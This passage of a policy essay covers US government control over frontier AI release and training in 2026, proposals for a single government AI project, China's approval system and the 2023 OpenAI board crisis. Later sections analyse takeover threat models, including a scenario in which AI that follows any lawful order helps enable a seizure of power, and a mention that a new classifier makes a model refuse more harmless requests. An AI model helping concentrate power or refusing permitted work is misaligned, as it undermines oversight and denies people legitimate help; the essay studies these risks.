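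Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because he restricted people from every foreign country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. He also cited a provision of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision before.

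The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to France. The rule does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

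There has to be a release, however, and it's doubtful that a customer who uses a model remotely receives one. The model runs on a company's servers, and the customer receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein thinks the House did so because such controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

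Commerce could reply that use gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign lab can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, though slowly and with difficulty. The deemed-export rule excludes that version anyway.

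Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers. It would support blocking all answers only if the safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

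The government's case was strongest for the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a company that lets a foreign employee work on them directly is probably releasing technology. Export law is therefore a better basis for controls on a lab's foreign researchers than for controls on its customers.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. Anthropic, which had far more at stake, complied and negotiated. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit, which made settling the legal question far less urgent.

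### The terms on which the models came back

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

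On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. According to Spencer Fane, the withdrawal letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change." The letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

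Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic said government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the government had needed to recall the model.

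Anthropic promised the government early access to its strongest future models, technical staff to help with testing, and "a significant compute allocation" for government research. It had cooperated with federal testers for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. But it announced the larger commitments just as the government was deciding whether its main product could return. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had another reason to please the administration. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to list its shares. Few investors want to buy into a business whose products the government might shut down.

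Lutnick said Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had denied that approval was required.

### GPT-5.6 waits its turn

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. It had planned to launch the model for everyone, but began with a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that the government had asked for the limited launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

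For two weeks, observers had wondered whether the government was treating Anthropic as a special case or starting a policy for the whole industry. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the delay of GPT-5.6 that the policy was industry-wide.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best product within hours. It might have agreed anyway, since Altman had publicly welcomed the executive order and the company was planning to lobby for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Even so, OpenAI said such government reviews were not sustainable.

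### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Trump had classified the cyber test but not the framework. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government was not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified "to everyone." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House went through the final version with invited companies. Companies it did not invite still did not know what it said, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

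What the public knows comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the August meeting said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
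- A company can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible.
- A mixed group of administration officials, and no single agency, conducts the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have only limited use of it.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. This leaves out the Chinese open models that worry many American officials, though a voluntary program could hardly have bound their developers. American companies disagree about whether the exclusion helps open developers by sparing them a review or hurts them because customers may prefer government-approved models.

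Secrecy favors large companies because a lab that knows the threshold can choose its launch date and prepare the right evidence, while a lab that doesn't know has to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework." On October 13, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still did not know for certain which models the framework covered.

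The government has also released less information about its tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish reports on the models it reviewed. Administration officials told it to pause those reports while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources.

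### The September accord

At the end of September, Trump signed voluntary safety commitments with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The plan has four points and centers on independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also provides for oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

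On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines under the accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

The accord comes closer than the summer's measures to covering the training of successor models, because internal controls can govern how a company develops and uses a model before release. But it gives nobody outside the companies a veto, and the companies hire their own auditors.

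### Was Anthropic singled out?

The closest comparison for judging whether the government played favorites is between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How | License requirement with criminal penalties | Request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | No customers | Selected partners |
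| Time until the government's go-ahead | 18 days | 12 days from limited launch |

The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but there may be innocent reasons for the difference. GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market, and the government says Anthropic had refused an informal request of the kind that OpenAI accepted. GPT-5.5 is a more telling comparison because the government left it on sale even though, if Anthropic's tests are right, it could do everything described in the Amazon report.

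The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk," a label used to keep suppliers the government distrusts out of its systems. When Lutnick's letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

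The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models created a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

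Both rulings concern what the government buys, and neither decided whether Commerce could lawfully restrict Fable 5. But they show how slowly courts work compared with AI companies. The first ruling came about half a year after the dispute began, and by then Anthropic had lost and regained its best model.

Hegseth's remarks and the August ruling make it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but they don't prove it, because the Pentagon and the Commerce Department are different bodies and Commerce restored the models fairly quickly. Officials could have dispelled the suspicion by publishing the test that Fable 5 failed and the results for comparable models.

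### Licensing in practice

The Just Security essay appeared before the letter of June 12 but anticipated much of what followed. It applies Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint to Trump's way of governing. In a "Chokepoint State," officials build their power by controlling crucial points of access. The essay predicted that the largest AI companies would willingly join a voluntary scheme, help write its rules, become its trusted partners and gain protection from smaller competitors.

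The August framework fits that prediction well, since three leading labs commented on the draft and many smaller companies never saw the result. The June letter fits it less well, because the first company the government punished was one of the largest, and its standing with the administration mattered more than its size. The essay also predicted that courts would stop any compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. Commerce reduced the risk of being blocked in court by relying on a law written for exports.

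The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the most direct accusation. In its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner accepts that no single step amounted to licensing, but argues that together the steps gave the president control over what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He adds that under secret rules, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that officials have done anything of the kind, though an outsider could not currently find out if they had.

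Some critics of the arrangement were not opponents of the administration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not because of a phone call. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that an "is informed" letter did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications. A license application from Anthropic would therefore have received a broader review than the order requiring the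 license did.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If a model in public use can help people attack hospitals or power grids, officials can't spend a year writing a new rule. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But urgency can't explain why the framework was still secret in October, when nobody was waiting for an emergency decision on Fable 5.

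There are also good reasons to classify the test itself. A company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and attackers might learn something from the questions. But the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the names of the officials who decide, the deadline for a decision and the reasons for choosing a trusted partner without revealing any test questions.

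Kessler came close to conceding Conner's main point. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. The scheme is voluntary in that no law punishes a company for staying out, but a company that does so risks an order that can arrive on a Friday evening and take effect within hours. The government needs to use this power only occasionally, because each company can see what happened to the last one that resisted.

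### From release to research

The government's actions in the summer of 2026 all concerned finished models. It neither asked any company for permission to inspect a training plan nor halted a training run. But the June letter affected the people who work on the next model as well as customers.

From June 12 to June 26, Anthropic could not lawfully let employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents use its two strongest models. Rozenshtein warned that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. The restriction could also slow work on a successor, since researchers at the leading labs now depend on their best models to write code and run experiments.

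The earlier delay calculation gives an upper limit for the damage. If the letter had stopped all of Anthropic's research for those 14 days, an equal competitor would have gained a lead of about 5 percent with output doubling every six months, or about 17 percent with doubling every two months. The real loss was much smaller, because American employees kept their access and everyone could still use older models.

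The August framework could have a larger effect if reports about it are accurate. It would limit all of a company's employees, whatever their nationality, during a review of up to 30 days. Stopping research for a month would set a lab back about 12 percent against a competitor at the slower pace and 41 percent at the faster one. Labs that all went through equally long reviews would keep their relative positions but lose ground to developers outside the framework.

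Restricting employees' use of a model also has a safety benefit, because a model that is dangerous to sell may be dangerous to run inside the company that built it. But a rule nominally about release can then become a partial control on automated research, without any public decision that the government should have that control.

The episode does little to show that the government could approve or forbid training. American citizens who train a model on American chips in an American data center export nothing, so BIS could not restrict them just by sending a letter. It could require licenses for the foreign researchers who handle the weights, which would seriously slow many labs, but a lab with enough American staff could continue training. A general power to stop training runs would need a new law.

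Whoever held that power would also have less evidence than Commerce had in June. Fable 5 was a finished model that government testers had examined before its release. Outside experts could comment on it, and Anthropic could run the same task on its competitors' products. Even with that evidence, the two sides disagreed about whether the model was dangerous enough to recall. If an approver refused permission before training began, the company would have no way to prove the approver wrong.

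## Proposals for a single government-controlled AI project

The Commerce Department's June letter kept finished models from their users. A government with authority over training could go further and decide who builds the most advanced AI. It could use that authority to create a monopoly by refusing every applicant but one, by attaching conditions that amount to control, or by taking over the companies.

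### From approval to monopoly

Refusing applications takes a government little effort. It doesn't have to buy a company or hire researchers, and it can give a different reason for each refusal without announcing a monopoly. Requiring approval only for release is a weaker way to create a monopoly, because a company can keep building on an unreleased model for as long as its money lasts.

A government could gain control more gradually by imposing conditions on labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published after the dispute over Fable 5, describes how this might happen in the United States. The government first asks for information, such as test results and the location of large computing clusters. It then makes its permission conditional on access to training runs and a say in risky uses. Later, classified work moves into secure facilities and officials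 direct part of the lab's computing capacity. The company remains privately owned throughout, much like a defense contractor. According to the article, outright nationalization is likely only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

It names four events that could push Washington further:

- A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
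- Officials learn of a major training run too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- China achieves a breakthrough.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was an early version of the first.

The essay *Soft Nationalization* also expects the government to gain influence through many separate policies. It considers a consolidated project unlikely because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. In the discussion below the essay, one of its writers adds that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants control only over uses that affect national security. It is easier to separate those uses from others than to separate training in the same way, since one successor model may both write spreadsheets and find flaws in military software.

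### Who has called for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He argued that no startup could keep such a system safe from Chinese spies, and that a technology he expected to decide wars should be under a constitutional chain of command rather than a chief executive. He also argued that a project with a secure lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage. He thought the companies would join through contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

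That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The details of the proposal had little in common with the Manhattan Project. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and top priority for AI in defense supply orders, all of which Congress could do while several labs kept competing.

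Trump made the same comparison in November 2025 when he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program. But its purpose is to apply AI to science, and it did not merge any labs. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued against a real Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because they expected rival countries to sabotage it before it could succeed.

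In 2026 several proposals came from people who distrusted AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that people who feared corporate control of AI founded both companies, and argue that market incentives then co-opted them. They want models aligned to democratic values instead of profit. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on October 30, Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth.

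Officials have been more cautious. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. In early June Trump expressed interest in the government owning shares in leading labs, as it already does in the chipmaker Intel. Owning shares would give the government a financial interest in some of the companies whose models it reviews.

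Public ownership would change who profits from AI, but it would not by itself make the officials in charge answerable to anyone. The Atomic Energy Commission, a public body, hid its reactor-cooling tests from Congress. A project owned jointly by several governments would at least deny any one of them sole control. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores that option. One model it considers is Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. A project based on Intelsat would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon.

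### Would one Western project be safer?

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. It tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

A single project would end the race among Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. The benefit could be modest, because regulation might also ease a race between separate companies, and competition gives them reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

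The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could speed up American development, and a bigger lead would leave more time to pause later. But a merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might centralize its own work in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. If leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to stop when stopping mattered most.

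Merging AI labs into one project would leave fewer security systems to defend and would probably bring in the government's best protection. But some weak points increase with the number of people and buildings, so a sufficiently large project could be more exposed than several small ones. It would also be a more tempting target. Suppose, for illustration, that several labs have a 12-month lead over China, with a 50 percent chance that China steals the best model and erases the lead. The expected lead is then 6 months. If merging extended the lead to 15 months but provoked attacks that raised the chance of theft to 60 percent, the expected lead would still be 6 months. Forethought thinks centralization would do more to prevent less capable thieves from stealing model weights than to prevent China from doing so.

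The note expresses more confidence that a single project would concentrate power. Without Western competitors, few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing in the project. The project would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also become more entangled with the government, partly because a president can work closely with one project more easily than with five.

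Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them. Companies that sell their best models to survive have a stronger reason to keep selling them than a monopoly that does so because of a policy.

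The note considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of a race between Western companies. Two years later, Congress has passed no law that does so, and the companies' commitments are voluntary. Having several projects therefore looks somewhat worse than it did in 2024.

The number of projects may also affect the risk of an accident. If each of five projects independently had a 5 percent chance of catastrophically losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project with the same odds. However, the labs use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so their failures would not be independent. If they all shared the same flaw, five projects would be little more dangerous than one. A single project could also be more careless than any of the five, since no competitor would be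 looking for its mistakes.

The argument against concentrating power has held up best. When the government's order took Fable 5 off the market, customers could still use other companies' models. With a single project, they would have had nothing comparable. But Forethought's distinction between rules and competition also shows a weakness in having one approver for several projects. If every lab needs the same body's permission to train, competition depends on policy. The approver can end it by changing its mind, so having several labs protects the public only if somebody can overrule the approver.

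### What the law allows

No American law gives the president a general power to merge AI companies or take them over. The closest tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the act authorizes such action depends on what the government demands.

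The Act is most commonly used to make a company serve the government before its other customers. Nobody seriously disputes that such a priority order could cover access to an AI model. The Act also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. These other powers are largely untested. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

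Hegseth could have demanded Claude without its contractual restrictions, or ordered Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If he had demanded only the first, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the government can use the Act to force a company to make one. By default, federal rules let companies reject orders for items they don't supply. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes, and compelled retraining might violate the company's freedom of speech.

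An order to train a successor for the government would face the same objection about new products. Allocating computing power looks like a more promising route to a single project, because chips and data centers already exist and the Act mentions materials and facilities. A president might try to direct both to one lab and leave its rivals short. But the Act restricts control over the general civilian supply of a material unless the president finds that it is scarce and critical and that defense needs can't otherwise be met. The powers are also temporary. Baker Donelson's *The Defense Production Act* notes that Congress extended them twice in late 2025, the second time to September 30, 2026. Any order after that date would depend on a further extension.

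None of this transfers ownership. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It covers "articles or materials," so a court might not extend it to a company that provides AI as a service.

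Congress could pass a new law to take over the labs, but the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Buying Anthropic at its May valuation, along with several other leading labs, would cost well over a trillion dollars. A voluntary merger would be cheaper. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits, but companies can refuse to join.

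The threat of an order may be enough to make a company cooperate. Defying an order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to halt the order immediately. The threat did not produce an agreement with Anthropic. After the company refused, the government turned to the supply-chain designation, according to Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026). A company less willing to lose government business might have given in. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the research center CSET, treats the Defense Production Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI and rejects the idea that the technology is ungovernable. But the Act is a tool for buying goods in an emergency, and it provides little guidance on how officials should run a permanent AI monopoly or who should be able to stop them.

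### A lab without its staff

Even with legal authority, a government that took over a lab would need people to run it. A production order binds the company but doesn't stop a researcher from resigning. In June 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen listed limits on the government's power over the labs. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, replied that automated research would let a state run the labs without their staff.

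Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, still warned in his essay *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that the order against Fable 5 could cripple AI progress in the United States and around the world. The two positions are compatible because stopping a lab is much easier than running one. An approver only needs to be able to stop labs, while a state monopoly also has to keep at least one of them working. Curran argues that AI could remove that obstacle.

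Whether it would do so depends on whether AI can do every essential part of the research, as well as on the share of the work it does. Suppose AI supplies nine tenths of a lab's research labor and half the human staff resign after a takeover. If AI can do everything those people did, the lab loses 5 percent of its labor and AI soon makes up the difference. But if every AI system needs a person to choose its tasks and judge its results, and the remaining staff are already fully occupied, half of the work stops. The staff keep their bargaining power as long as any essential part of the research needs them, even a small one.

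By that test, the future Curran described had not arrived by the fall of 2026, when METR found that Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training. A state that seized a lab and lost its best researchers would have had a powerful model but struggled to build a better one. If the extrapolation Mowshowitz reports is right, that protection could be largely gone by mid-2027.

Forethought warns that AI systems could be made loyal to a single leader, which would affect society beyond the labs. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If loyal AI systems removed that dependence, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, and a leader could eventually replace even loyal supporters.

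Employees of an AI project can refuse an order, resign, or report the order. Refusal can prevent one particular act, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to a minister. Resignations slow the whole project and warn outsiders that something is wrong. Reports give courts and legislators evidence that they might never get from the people in charge. Congress learned of the doubts about the Fermi reactor because a dissenting commissioner mentioned them. An AI system would disclose such doubts only if its developers had allowed for it.

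Human staff have often been a weak check, particularly on secret military work. Thousands of scientists and engineers worked on the Manhattan Project, but Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only physicist who left it for reasons of conscience. A government that selected its AI researchers for loyalty and restricted what each could see would hear few objections. Still, a leader who needs hundreds of experts has to worry that one of them will reveal what the project is doing.

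AI systems could take over part of this role if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends that systems used for AI research refuse to help insert secret loyalties or get around security. It also describes how such a safeguard might fall short. In its example, a lab's managers reject broader ethical limits because they would reduce productivity, and the lab replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any lawful instruction. The AI then carries out unethical but legal orders, including some that make a later seizure of power possible. A state that controlled the training could also remove the refusals from the next generation. Outsiders therefore have a strong reason to inspect how a government project trains its models and to keep AI of comparable ability themselves. Forethought advises making any single project resistant to coups, and avoiding centralization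 unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

### China's filing system

China shows that state approval can coexist with competition. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, oversees the system. Officials can reject a filing, so in practice the filing requirement works as release approval.

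The measures do not apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a successor model and use it for research without filing. A slow decision delays sales but doesn't produce the compounding gap that a delay in training could.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. There are fewer independent competitors than that, because many services rely on the same underlying models. But the filing system has not produced a monopoly, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, all develop their own leading models.

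The main reason seems to be that Beijing wants several developers. The Cairo Review describes China's AI policy as a plan for economic growth that depends on private companies, talented engineers and intense competition between cities. The state can already steer the labs through procurement, Communist Party channels and access to computing power, so it has little need to own them. The article concludes that China may be farther from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to steering its labs in practice.

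Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do. China's experience supports their argument about releasing models, but it is weak evidence about training, because China's filing rules don't cover it. It also does little to ease concerns about concentrated power. In Pettit's terms, Chinese labs have a master who mostly leaves them alone. The officials who tolerate competition could end it, and the labs have no independent court where they could challenge the Party.

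The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider harder measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if war threatened over Taiwan, or if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. Even then, it predicts tighter licensing and direct instructions before a formal takeover. One reason for restraint is that a nationalized lab might lose its best researchers and fall behind. If AI could do those researchers' work, Beijing would have much less to lose from a takeover.

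## Insider control of approval and the OpenAI board crisis

A person or body with the legal right to stop an AI project may not be able to use that right. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

### What the board could do

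OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money for computing power and put the nonprofit's board in control. The company's first duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their own returns (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

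OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company, so it had power over training as well as release. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described the company as "fully controlled by the Nonprofit" and said that Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no board seat. He also told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important," as quoted by Guest and Meaker (2023) in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

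OpenAI's board didn't always know what there was to approve. Helen Toner, a director, testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

### Why the directors acted

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. In its announcement, the board explained only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this hindered their work, and it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023).

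More detail came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to seek damaging testimony about Altman, but the witnesses were under oath.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." He then wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," and sent it as a disappearing email. He didn't show it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear.

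Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Fortune (2026)). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, chief technology officer at the time of the crisis, that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

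The directors had several witnesses, but much of the memo relied on one, Murati, who supplied most or all of its screenshots. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they concerned. When a lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters.

### Five days in November

The directors made Murati interim chief executive and replaced her within two days. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission.

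That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and thought Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Both ideas had some basis in OpenAI's principles. Its mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve the company, and in 2019 it had said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race. But employees had joined a successful company and owned stakes in it. The directors were asking them to accept that it might be destroyed, without telling them what Altman had done.

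Silicon Republic reported that about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. In the letter, published in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI." Sutskever signed too, and later said he had wanted to save the company.

Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors and called their handling of the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News).

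Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, though McCauley had the impression that he wanted the old leadership back. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* mentions that investors also took part in the negotiations. While negotiating his return on November 21, Altman texted Microsoft executives to ask for their views on possible new directors. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes the messages, which Musk's lawyers presented as evidence of Microsoft's influence. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

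The two sides reached a deal that day, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers.

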